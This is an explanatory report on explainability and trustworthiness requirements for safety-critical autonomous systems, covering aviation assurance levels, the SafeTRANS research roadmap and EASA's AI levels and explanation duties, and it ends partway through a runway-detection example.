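# Explainability and trustworthiness requirements for safety-critical autonomous systems

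## Safety-critical autonomy, explainability and trustworthiness defined

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or wrong behaviour can kill or injure people, such as aircraft flight controls or car brakes. A system is autonomous to the degree that it selects its own actions without a human directing or approving them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from a simple reaction to a sensor reading up to self-sufficiency in a complex environment. Driverless cars, inspection drones and some aircraft functions are both safety-critical and, to some degree, autonomous.

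Many of these systems now depend on machine learning. To make a system recognise pedestrians, for instance, engineers fit a mathematical model to many example images instead of writing rules. The results can be very good, but millions of numbers that no engineer chose determine the model's behaviour, and it is hard to work out from them why the system did what it did. Safety regulators want evidence that people can rely on such software (trustworthiness). In some cases they also want an account of how it reached a result (explainability), and a system can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

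### Explaining why a car braked

Suppose a driverless car brakes hard on an empty road for no reason its passengers can see. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three terms that apply to such an event. Transparency concerns "what happened". Here, the log records a brake command just after an alert from the front camera. Explainability concerns "how" it happened. The camera software classified a bridge's shadow as a parked lorry, and the planning software brakes for any stationary vehicle in its lane. Interpretability concerns "why" it happened, in terms of what the output means to the user. The car stops for obstacles to protect people, and this one was a false alarm.

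Other writers do not follow this scheme. *Transparent AI* (2025), an industry white paper, roughly reverses it, assigning the "how" question to interpretability and the "why" question to explainability. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and found no consensus on either word among the people who write standards. Farrell and colleagues still found none three years later. Readers therefore have to check how each regulation uses "explainable".

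A broad definition of explainability is the most useful for safety work. Explainability is the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system reached its result. This wording is close to the European aviation definition that Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, whether or not it explains a particular decision. A manufacturer could be fully transparent by publishing every number in a car's braking software without helping anyone understand why the car stopped. Interpretability is how easily a person can follow the model's own workings directly, which is possible with a ten-branch decision tree but not with a large neural network.

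An explanation also needs a recipient. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, define it as information that helps a representative of some target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. The single braking event therefore calls for several explanations:

- The passenger wants to know, within seconds, whether the car is in trouble and whether to do anything. "Stopped for a possible obstacle, moving off shortly" is enough. A map of the camera pixels that triggered the alert would be useless.
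- The certifier, who approves the design before it goes on sale, has little interest in one stop. The useful information is which kinds of scene cause false braking, how often, and whether the same weakness could make the car fail to brake for a real lorry.
- The investigator arrives after another car has run into the back of this one, and has to reconstruct this stop and no other: what the sensors registered, how the software classed it, which version was running. All of that depends on what the car recorded.

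*Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from a University of York programme on assuring autonomy, distinguishes global explanations, which cover the logic of a whole model, from local ones, which cover a single decision. Developers mostly need global explanations, while users and accident investigators mostly need local ones. Explainability also differs by timing. Operational explainability serves the person using the system, in time to act, while development and post-operational explainability serves developers, certifiers, maintainers and investigators before or after use.

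Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) argue in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that certifiers can treat a model as a black box. They contend that network designs are too numerous and change too fast for anyone to certify each one's inner workings, and that a rule allowing only interpretable models would sacrifice performance that could itself save lives. In their view, insight into a model's layers may help with debugging, but the certifier should judge how the whole system performs. However, certification then depends entirely on the test data, and as Ward points out, looking inside a model can reveal gaps in that data.

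### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the property a system has when evidence justifies relying on it for a stated purpose. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, ties any evaluation to the setting in which the system will operate. For example, a braking system with an excellent record in dry daylight may well be untrustworthy in snow.

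Trust is an attitude or estimate that a person or a machine holds about the system, and it can be too high or too low. Over-trust is confidence that the system does not merit, and under-trust is a refusal to rely on a system that merits reliance. In automated driving, over-trust leads to misuse and under-trust to disuse, according to *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026). A safety driver who stops watching the road after months of uneventful trips is over-trusting. An owner who switches off automatic braking after two false stops, although it prevents far more crashes than it causes, is under-trusting. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from relying too much on a machine, which are following a wrong recommendation and missing an event because the machine did not flag it.

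Trust can also match trustworthiness by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) treats trust as warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A calm voice and a well-designed screen can raise passengers' trust without any change to the brakes, and presumably so can a fluent but false explanation. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that even a perfectly safe system will be blindly accepted or completely rejected if no stakeholder understands it. That may be true, but passengers don't need to understand the system themselves. Few of them could explain an autopilot, yet their confidence in it is about right because it rests on accident records and on regulators who examined the design.

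Putting a number on the mismatch takes two measurements. *CRiDiT* (2026), a research testbed, starts from an estimate of the user's trust, H, and subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, M:

Δ = H − M

If Δ is larger than a chosen threshold τ, the user over-trusts the system. If Δ is below −τ, the user under-trusts it, and anything in between counts as well calibrated. With H at 0.9, M at 0.6 and τ at 0.1, the gap of 0.3 indicates over-trust and triggers a warning to the user. Designers can set τ lower where the risk is higher. Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating M. If the testers overrate the system as much as its users do, the gap is zero and the over-trust goes undetected.

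### Severity, likelihood and assurance levels

Since long before machine learning, safety engineers have decided how much evidence a system needs by asking how bad a failure would be, and they require worse failures to be rarer. Civil aviation has the most developed version of this approach. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failure conditions on large aeroplanes into five classes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The last column of the table below gives the software grade that usually goes with each class.

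| Class | Worst effects | Highest allowed likelihood per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
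| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

The target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from British officials' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of those, so they set a limit of one per ten million hours for all such faults together. Because checking that total proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred distinct ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, which comes to one per billion hours. The target applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, though people often quote it as if it applied to the whole aircraft.

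A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours, so no manufacturer can demonstrate the figure by flying. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent components each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. This result depends on the components being independent, which the FAA protects with a separate rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. A good calculation is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

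This method suits parts that wear out, but software faults are mistakes present from the first day, with no natural failure rate to multiply. For complex systems, aviation therefore adds development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of a failure determines the assurance level, which sets how rigorous this work must be. In an illustrative analysis for an autonomous aircraft, Durand and colleagues rate a wrong pitch angle as catastrophic (level A) but a camera network's failure to detect the runway as only major (level C), because the network does not operate the controls and conventional safety layers monitor its output. Without these layers, the same network would need a stricter level.

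### Where a learned model breaks the chain

Manufacturers usually get airborne software approved by following DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept as one way to comply. Its central criterion for level A software is traceability, which Zietsman (2026) describes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* as two-way. Every requirement must be traceable to source code and test cases, and every piece of code must be traceable to a requirement. Certifiers treat code that can't be traced to a requirement as a fault, even if it works properly.

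In a conventional braking program with the requirement "brake if an object is less than 30 metres ahead", an engineer can point to the line that compares the distance with 30 and to tests at 29 and 31 metres. If the object detector is a neural network, it passes an image through layers of arithmetic governed by millions of weights. The code that runs the arithmetic is short and traceable, but it would be nearly the same in a network that detected cats. The network detects lorries because of its weights, which training set automatically from data. No weight, and no group of weights that anyone can identify in advance, corresponds to the requirement.

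Neural networks also make testing harder. Engineers normally check how much of a program's code their tests have exercised, because unexercised code may hide faults. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100 per cent and the measure becomes worthless. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Europe's aviation safety regulator, also recognises the problem, and slides on its AI work list development assurance frameworks "not adapted to learning and inference" among its concerns.

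One substitute is to trace the data and measure performance statistically. Durand and colleagues propose that the manufacturer keep a version history of all data and reserve a test set that the developers never see. How much of this is required depends on the assurance level. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below a given limit is about three divided by that limit. Their runway detector has a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches, so it would need about 30,000 representative approaches without a failure. A limit of one in a billion would require three billion. Durand and colleagues partly avoid this problem by searching simulated conditions for likely failures instead of sampling blindly, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature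 review which concluded that no single method is enough at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the system's architecture each meet some of a certifier's needs.

### What a document can compel

Four kinds of document set requirements for these systems, and they differ greatly in how binding they are. For example, the American regulation requires that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one, and an aircraft that does not comply cannot be certified. The billion-hour target comes instead from the FAA circular, which is non-binding guidance. The circular describes one acceptable way to comply, and manufacturers may propose another.

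A technical standard such as DO-178C comes from a professional body and has no legal force of its own. It gains legal force when a regulator recognises it as a means of compliance, or when a law or contract cites it. A company may use a different method, but must then persuade the regulator that this method is as good, which gives it a strong incentive to follow the standard. A roadmap is weaker still. It sets out what an authority or industry group intends to study, write or permit, and roughly when. It binds nobody, including the organisation that wrote it, but a manufacturer planning a product ten years ahead should take it into account.

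Documents with less legal force tend to be more detailed, so the binding text may contain very little about explanation. Nannini and colleagues found that policies often use coarse notions of what an explanation is, which leaves considerable discretion to whoever has to provide one.

### Limits of use, and links to the outside

Any claim that a system is safe applies only under certain conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. For an autonomous aircraft, these include locations, weather, time of day and types of runway. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That evidence must cover the conditions in the operational design domain, because evidence gathered in clear weather doesn't show that the system is safe in fog.

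Network-dependent functions need data, permission or help that arrives over a communication link, so the safety case has to cover the loss of that link. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work and the signal may drop out. The engineers concentrated on a function that lets the drone retrace its path and land without help. Stopping is not automatically safe for a machine in the air, and in a mine a collision could at worst start a fire or an explosion.

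Four questions come out of these definitions, and they apply equally to a law, an accident and a technical proposal:

1. Who must get an explanation, and when? A pilot with seconds to act and an investigator with months need different things.
2. How does the rule or method sort systems by risk? Aviation starts from the severity of a failure, but that is not the only possible basis.
3. What happens to a network-dependent function when the network fails?
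4. Does anyone express trust as a number, and could an outsider check it?

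## The SafeTRANS roadmap for safe and explainable AI

SafeTRANS is a German association of companies and research institutes that work on safety-critical computer systems, mainly in transport. It lists shaping research agendas and starting research projects among its activities (SafeTRANS, 2020). It published its *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) on 1 December of that year, but the contributors had submitted a nearly identical version to the German research ministry in December 2021. Experts from Bosch, SAP, Siemens, Trumpf, Volkswagen and ZF supplied the industrial priorities, and a group of mostly professors supplied the scientific questions. Werner Damm, the association's chairman, moderated.

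The roadmap is partly a funding proposal. SafeTRANS wanted to launch a Joint German Research Center and a large "lighthouse" project, so the contributors had an incentive to emphasize unsolved problems. None of them came from a regulator, though the aviation regulators EASA and the FAA have published their own roadmaps.

### What is missing before approval

The roadmap contains 47 research challenges in eight groups. A company seeking approval for a driverless taxi that has to recognise a child running after a ball would face most of them between the first data collection and the certificate.

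The company first has to define the operational design domain and list everything in it that is relevant to the car. SafeTRANS gives the example of a database that labels people as pedestrians without separating adults from children. A system that relies on it may predict that every pedestrian will watch the traffic, but a child chasing a ball does not. Engineers have rules of thumb for finding such distinctions, but no way to show that the list is complete.

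The training data must also reflect how often things occur in real traffic, which differs between cities such as Bombay and Berlin. Rare events are the hardest to cover, because nobody can ethically stage thousands of scenes in which children run in front of cars. Simply adding data and computing power is inefficient. The roadmap cites an estimate that the computing needed grows in practice with the ninth power of the improvement in performance, so halving the error rate takes 2⁹, or about 500, times as much computing.

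Engineers can check a requirement such as "never two trains on the same track segment." For a learned pedestrian detector, however, the only specification is usually the set of labels on the training images. Without explicit requirements, testers cannot systematically derive test cases.

The company then needs guarantees about the detector's behaviour. Researchers often test robustness by changing an image by a small, mathematically bounded amount and checking whether the detector's output changes. SafeTRANS objects that these bounds have little to do with what happens on a road, and that the tests mostly ignore how dangerous each mistake would be. Mistaking a child for an adult is usually less serious than mistaking a child for a plastic bag. The detector should also report how uncertain it is, but neural networks tend to be overconfident when an input is unlike their training data. The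 roadmap therefore requires that the system never underestimate the likelihood of a dangerous situation or overestimate the likelihood of a safe one. SafeTRANS found almost no research on guaranteeing all these properties at once.

Even a good detector is only one component of a system. Engineers normally verify components separately and combine the results, but they do not yet understand how the properties of learned components combine. Redundancy is particularly difficult because two detectors trained on the same images may miss the same child. SafeTRANS wants statistical methods for measuring how independent such components are.

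Finally, the company has to assemble the evidence into a safety case and keep it valid. Data that represented city traffic in 2000 no longer did so in 2020, because e-scooters had appeared. SafeTRANS asks for ways to recertify systems continuously, including systems that could recertify themselves after a change, though regulators seem very unlikely to accept that soon.

The contributors also tried to work out which research mattered most. Each company rated its industrial problems from 1 to 10, and the team scored from 0 to 1 how much each research challenge would help with each problem. In the published example for one unnamed company, 43 of the 47 challenges receive the maximum score for "system safety", which would have given the ministry little help in deciding what to fund first.

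### Who gets an explanation

The SafeTRANS roadmap gives no single definition of explainability. The closest it comes is a transparency requirement that people be able to understand "why and how the AI algorithm is deriving its decisions", where it treats explainability and interpretability as related qualities. Elsewhere it defines interpretability more narrowly, as a model's ability to explain its predictions with a limited set of predictors. Its distinction between explanation and comprehension is more useful, because a system may produce a correct explanation that its operator cannot absorb in the two seconds available.

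The roadmap covers several groups of people:

- Operators need explanations in real time, suited to what they already know. This is operational explainability.
- People who analyse a failure need a record of the system's reasons that lets them trace the cause, in a form they can interpret.
- Developers can use explanations to find flaws in a model and retrain it.

Certification bodies get the safety case. Passengers and pedestrians have no explanation requirement of their own.

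SafeTRANS distinguishes three forms of explanation for operators, which it calls "happens because", "happens unless" and "best avoided by". A car might report that it is stopping because there is an object in its lane, that it will stop unless it changes lane, or that moving left now is the best way to avoid stopping. The roadmap leaves open which form suits which situation, how to measure whether an explanation reflects what the model did, and whether a full account of the model's reasoning would be as complicated as the model itself.

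Handing control back to a driver shows how hard real-time explanation is. At level 3 of the SAE scale of driving automation, the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. At level 4, the car does not depend on the driver to take over in time. According to SafeTRANS, some companies considered a safe level 3 handover unsolvable with current techniques, because drivers would need so long to understand the situation that the manufacturer might as well build level 4. SafeTRANS proposes giving the system a model of its operator's attention, training and knowledge of the situation, so that it can supply exactly the information the operator lacks. Engineers would then have to validate this model too, so this kind of explanation adds to what the safety case must cover.

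*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a June 2026 report on a workshop held in June 2024, considers a wider audience for explanations, including regulators and lawyers. The 30 participants, mostly from universities, also wanted explanations of the engineering process, such as whether the developers had tested enough. These are probably more useful to a regulator than an explanation of any single decision.

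### Narrow and wide domains instead of risk categories

The SafeTRANS roadmap classifies operational design domains as narrow or wide, but it does not classify applications by risk. It mentions safety integrity levels, which industrial safety standards use to match the rigour of the work to the risk, much as aviation uses assurance levels. However, it does not assign a level to any application or explain how a learned component could qualify for one.

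| | Narrow domain | Wide domain |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Closed or protected, with few kinds of encounter | Open, with many kinds of encounter |
| How engineers set the limits | Often with explicit rules | Often by learning them from data |
| Validation | Comparatively straightforward | Often no known method |
| Main obstacle | The cost of keeping the domain closed | The lack of trustworthy technology and approval procedures |

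SafeTRANS uses the driverless Line 1 of the Paris Metro as its example of a narrow domain. The construction of the track and stations keeps people and other trains out of the train's path, so the software never has to recognise a child on the rails. A robotaxi in mixed city traffic would presumably count as operating in a wide domain.

These categories measure how hard it is to gather evidence, not how much harm a failure could do. A metro train can kill far more people than a delivery robot on a pavement, although the robot has the wider domain. An earlier SafeTRANS roadmap on human-machine systems did not sort by risk either, and described its categories as grades of complexity.

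One group at the 2024 workshop rated risk on a scale from 0 to 5, as the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability. It also rated nine other characteristics, including how open the environment is and how quickly a human would have to take over. Every system scored 4 or 5 for risk, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, so the scale barely separated them. The group called its ratings subjective and used them to help engineers choose verification techniques. The other nine characteristics may matter more for that purpose.

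### Cooperation and lost connections

Vehicles that cooperate need sufficiently similar beliefs about the situation and about one another's plans. If two cars have different estimates of one car's speed, a joint manoeuvre can end in a crash. SafeTRANS asks how to keep such beliefs consistent in real time, and how to reach a safe fallback when a rare event makes the planned cooperation impossible. The second question is the closest the roadmap comes to addressing the loss of a communication link, but the roadmap does not cover how long a vehicle may keep using old data after the link drops, or what a remote control centre should do.

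Manufacturers may move some demanding AI functions to the cloud because the computers in vehicles may be too weak to run them. SafeTRANS is similarly concerned that an update or an attack could change a cloud service for all its users at once, and somebody would have to anticipate the effects. It does not discuss outages, although a car that relied on a server to recognise obstacles would lose that ability if the connection failed. Systems for narrow domains also have this problem, since SafeTRANS notes that they often rely on sensors in the infrastructure. Some of the systems that are easiest to approve may therefore depend heavily on equipment outside the vehicle.

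The workshop's case studies include a French army challenge in which people in a vehicle work with robots in the field. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists among its open questions how to guarantee that a robot will retrace its path on its own after losing contact. Engineers chose the same fallback for the mine inspection drone, but neither document states it as a general requirement.

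### Measuring confidence

SafeTRANS proposes "key trustworthiness indicators" for accuracy, interpretability, robustness, fairness and data efficiency. For example, a statistical test would show whether a model's robustness exceeds a set threshold. The roadmap lists the indicators under users' trust, but they would measure the model, so they belong under trustworthiness. An outsider could in principle check them, but they do not yet have formulas or thresholds.

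A second proposal is for the system to estimate its confidence during operation by measuring how far its current input lies from the data used to train or test it. A short distance would normally mean high confidence. The weakness, as SafeTRANS itself warns, is that the similarity a network computes can differ greatly from a human expert's judgment. The workshop participants describe a system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. Such a picture may well lie close to the pedestrians in the training images, in which case the system would assign high confidence to its mistake.

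An earlier SafeTRANS roadmap, published in 2021 on human-machine systems, included "How is trust represented in a technical system?" in a list of open problems, which Bolles (2022) quotes in *New systems engineering approach for autonomous systems*. In 2026, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still treated it as an open question whether engineers can combine the results of different verification methods into one overall level of confidence. Work on connected vehicles addresses the narrower problem of calculating trust in received data.

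### Progress by late 2026

The SafeTRANS roadmap has no timetable, even for the research centre and lighthouse project it announces. The association's page *Strategic R&D alignment (roadmaping)* describes both in the same words, as plans. It is unclear whether the centre ever opened. The research goals are mostly questions with no test for whether they have been answered, so the only practical way to judge progress is to see whether specialists still regard the problems as open.

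*Controlling Risk for Highly Automated Transportation Systems Operating in Complex Open Environments* (Benedikt, Böde and colleagues, 2024), a SafeTRANS white paper, sets out an approach to limiting the risk when a vehicle misreads its surroundings. The testing company TÜV Nord Mobility was among the contributors, according to SafeTRANS's *White Paper of the Closing the Gap Initiative* (2025). A research project with the same title followed, running from October 2025 to September 2028 with 24 partners and a budget of €29 million. In *CONTROL*, Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute and one of the partners, describes a tool it is developing to measure disagreement between cameras, radar and laser sensors in real time, so that the vehicle can adapt, for instance by slowing down.

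Verification has advanced further. Researchers can now prove some properties of individual neural networks, and they compare their tools in a dedicated competition. But *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still lists two of SafeTRANS's central goals as unsolved: extending such proofs to whole systems, and combining different kinds of evidence into a convincing safety case.

The workshop participants did set out a timetable, in three stages:

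- Within 10 years, they want shared test cases, standard terminology, scoring rubrics and templates for evidence.
- In 10 to 20 years, they expect reusable patterns for safety cases and languages for specifying what each component assumes and guarantees.
- "Broad regulatory acceptance" comes after more than 20 years, which means 2046 or later if the count starts with the report's publication.

The stages have no budgets or responsible organisations. Robotaxis already carry passengers in several cities, so individual approvals have not waited for the research.

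### Grounds for rejecting a system

If the robotaxi company reported that its detector found 99.9 per cent of pedestrians in testing, a regulator who thought this too low would find no figure in either document to support a refusal. SafeTRANS wants "objective pass and fail criteria" but leaves researchers to develop them. It also wants each release to pass "maturity gates" but does not define any. It criticises the common principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, because engineers can hardly measure how much risk many methods remove.

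A few of SafeTRANS's requirements are specific enough to apply. A learned component must operate only in conditions that match its training data, and a monitor must detect when the conditions no longer match. A regulator could reasonably reject a robotaxi without such a monitor. If the robotaxi had one, though, the regulator would still not know how many changes in conditions the monitor could acceptably miss.

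The workshop participants likewise left open how many tests are enough. They raised the possibility that AI may for now belong only in parts of a system that are not themselves safety-critical, which would give regulators a much simpler criterion. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude any robotaxi that relies on a learned detector to avoid hitting pedestrians.

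## European aviation: EASA's AI levels and explanation duties

EASA already applies a milder form of that rule to aircraft. Since March 2024, its guidance has excluded learned components from software levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, but allowed them at level C and below. A level C failure can still injure people, so EASA accepts machine learning in some safety-critical work. In return, it expects manufacturers to explain their systems to several kinds of people, and it grades each system by how much authority it has relative to the pilot or controller.

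### From a task force to draft rules

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published its first roadmap in February 2020. A concept paper on systems that only assist people followed in December 2021. EASA uses concept papers to tell industry what it expects before writing any rules. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) widened the plan from machine learning to older techniques, such as expert systems that reason from rules written by people. One reason was that some applicants were returning to those techniques because of aviation's safety standards. Presumably they found a traceable method easier to justify than a neural network.

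Three more documents came out of this roadmap:

| Date | Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Systems that assist people or work in a team with them | Guidance |
| November 2025 | NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Draft, comments closed in March 2026 |
| June 2026 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Advanced automation, reinforcement learning, symbolic AI | Draft guidance, comments closed in August 2026 |

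A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a set of draft rules that EASA publishes for public comment. EASA based this one on Issue 2, according to the terms of reference in its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped to develop it included Boeing, Thales, Amazon, the training company CAE and the American regulator. Some of the companies that will have to meet the rules therefore helped to write them, which is normal in aviation, where manufacturers have much of the technical knowledge.

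### What binds a manufacturer today

None of these documents is law. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments on NPA 2025-07 or issued the second proposal, which was due in 2026.

The first proposal contains only general specifications. The second will connect them to the regulations that govern particular activities, and until that happens they will have little effect on any particular aircraft. EASA's terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment, on subjects from the airworthiness of new aircraft to air traffic control and ground handling. The work must also satisfy the EU's AI Act, whose Article 108 brings the Act's high-risk requirements into aviation law.

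For now, ordinary aviation law applies to learned components, and it requires a safety assessment and a security assessment for any system. EASA can add requirements to individual projects through special conditions, which a regulator writes for design features that its existing rules did not anticipate. By May 2023, EASA was using special conditions to apply its concept papers to certification projects. The guidance can therefore be binding for one applicant and optional for others. *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, from the British regulator (UK CAA), takes a similar approach and adopts EASA's framework.

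### AI levels: who decides and who can override

EASA divides AI systems into three levels in Issue 2, each with two sub-levels. The scale measures authority. Imagine that a storm closes an aircraft's destination and the flight has to go somewhere else:

| AI level | EASA's description | In the diversion example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The system displays the weather around nearby airports. |
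| 1B | Assistance in choosing decisions and actions | The system ranks three airports. The pilot picks one and flies there. |
| 2A | Cooperation | The pilot picks an airport, and the system reroutes the aircraft while the pilot watches. |
| 2B | Collaboration | Pilot and system work out the plan together and reassign tasks as the weather changes. |
| 3A | Decisions and actions by the system, safeguarded by a human | The system diverts the aircraft, and a remote supervisor monitors it. |
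| 3B | Unsupervised decisions and actions | The system diverts the aircraft, and nobody supervises it. |

Levels 1 and 2 differ in who carries out the action. At Level 1 the system may give advice, but the human carries out every action. At Level 2 the system may select and carry out actions, but the human can override it at any time. At Level 3 the system has full authority to decide and act.

EASA (2026) has since described a Level 0 for software that analyses information without interacting directly with an end user or contributing to a decision.

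FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews compare options and identify what is uncertain. According to Ryan, Kairós insists that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". On that description, the system would probably count as Level 1B. If it also entered the chosen route into the flight computer by itself, it would move to Level 2, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

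EASA holds the end user accountable for the operation at Level 2 as well as Level 1, so a pilot may have to answer for an action that the software chose and carried out. This is fair only if the pilot can understand what the system is doing soon enough to stop it. EASA acknowledges that Level 3 will require reconsidering accountability.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect Level 2 or 3A systems to be approved before 2035, and puts approval of Level 3B at 2050. He advises flight schools to concentrate on Level 1.

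### Assurance levels: how bad a failure would be

EASA adjusts its demands to both a system's AI level and the older assurance level, because the AI level does not indicate how much harm the system could do. An instrument that shows a pilot in cloud which way is up has no authority, yet a believable but wrong reading can destroy the aircraft. A robot that sweeps an empty hangar at night may make every decision itself without endangering anyone.

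EASA limits machine learning by assurance level. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, EASA will initially accept no learned component containing items at levels A or B. For air traffic control, which has its own software grades, it excludes the two strictest. For unsupervised learning in aircraft, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, EASA will accept only level D, the level at which a failure has minor effects.

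EASA's two reasons are that there is little operating experience with its new guidance, and that there is no accepted way yet to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. One such objective concerns generalisation, meaning performance on data the model has never seen. To meet it, a manufacturer would need a credible bound on how much worse the model may perform in service than in testing. EASA considers the methods for this even less mature for unsupervised learning, so it sets a stricter limit there.

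In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes reduce their work by developing a component to a lower assurance level when an independent component backs it up. EASA does not allow such reductions for items inside a learned component. This restriction seems sensible given SafeTRANS's warning about detectors trained on the same images.

The limit still leaves room for learned software in important functions. It applies to the component, and the rest of the system partly determines how much harm that component can do. The runway detector that Durand and colleagues rated at level C would fall within EASA's limit, but could exceed it if engineers wired the detector directly to the controls. In practice, the limit pushes manufacturers towards designs in which ordinary software has final control.

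The later texts keep some limit on criticality. In Halldale's article, EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems", but does not give the cut-off. Its announcement of Proposed Issue 3 mentions no relaxation. The extension to Level 3 does not itself relax the limit, because criticality depends on the harm a failure could do, not on the degree of automation. EASA could still refuse a purely advisory system for a task where failure kills, even if it approved a fully automatic one for a task where failure does little harm.

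### Why the system may not learn in flight

EASA bars certified systems from learning while in operation. Manufacturers have to train the model beforehand, freeze it, and introduce any later version through a controlled, documented change.

EASA replaces part of traditional development assurance with "learning assurance", which extends the search for errors to the learning process. The finished component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new data. This evidence applies only to one set of weights. If a landing aid adjusted its weights after every flight, it would no longer be the version that the certifier had assessed, and a fleet of 100 aircraft would soon contain 100 different networks.

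A second problem with learning in flight is that the aircraft has no reliable source of correct answers. During training, people label where the runway is. In service, a system that mistakes a taxiway for a runway might train on that error as if it were correct, which would reinforce the error.

This rule delays adaptation to new conditions. If an airline starts flying to an airport with unusual markings, the system can't adapt on its own. The operator has to notice the poorer performance through in-service monitoring, and the manufacturer then has to collect data, retrain and test the system, and get the change accepted. EASA requires organisations to define measurable performance indicators for this monitoring and to detect deviations from them.

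Reinforcement learning, which EASA has added in Proposed Issue 3, trains a model by trial and error, rewarding good results and penalising bad ones. It is compatible with the bar on learning in operation because developers can do all the training in a simulator and freeze the model before it flies. Producing the evidence is harder, however, because there are no labelled examples to compare the model's choices with, and a badly designed reward can teach it unwanted behaviour.

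### Two duties to explain

EASA groups its expectations into four "building blocks". The first, trustworthiness analysis, covers safety, security and ethics, and every applicant must complete it in full. The other three are AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation, and their depth depends on the AI level and the criticality of the application. Explainability appears in two of the blocks because EASA divides it by audience.

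EASA treats development and post-operational explainability as part of AI assurance. It is meant for people ranging from engineers to accident investigators, who want to trace causes from input to output, find the conditions in which the model performs badly, and detect bias in the data. An applicant has to identify these people, establish what each group needs to know, and choose methods that provide that information.

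Operational explainability belongs to human factors, and serves pilots and air traffic controllers. They need to anticipate what the system will do and to understand what it has just done. The applicant has to settle several things for them:

- **Content.** Some outputs need no explanation. Where one is necessary, it should help the user judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate, and its form should be clear.
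- **Level of detail.** This depends on the task, the situation and the user's expertise. Users should be able to ask for more.
- **Timing.** An explanation may come before, during or after an action, depending on how urgent the situation is.
- **Validity.** The explanation has to be correct. A plausible story that does not match how the system reached its result fails this test.

Under a further group of EASA objectives, the system should monitor whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain, indicate the level of confidence in its output, and alert users when either falls outside the specified limits. It should also record these indications and any other data needed to explain its behaviour afterwards. EASA expects user training to cover how to respond to the alerts.

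EASA warned in the same concept paper that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of the objectives it sets. Validity is probably the hardest to meet. Engineers can test whether pilots find an explanation clear, but to test whether it is true they need some independent knowledge of what the network did. That knowledge is hard to get because the network is opaque, which is also why an explanation is needed.

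### A camera that looks for the runway

The examples in Issue 2 range from suggesting radio frequencies to pilots to finding damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. One is a visual landing guidance system, which EASA studied with Daedalean, a Swiss company. Such a system uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images and turns the runway's position into guidance for the pilot. The system belongs to Level 1 if the pilot still flies the aircraft.

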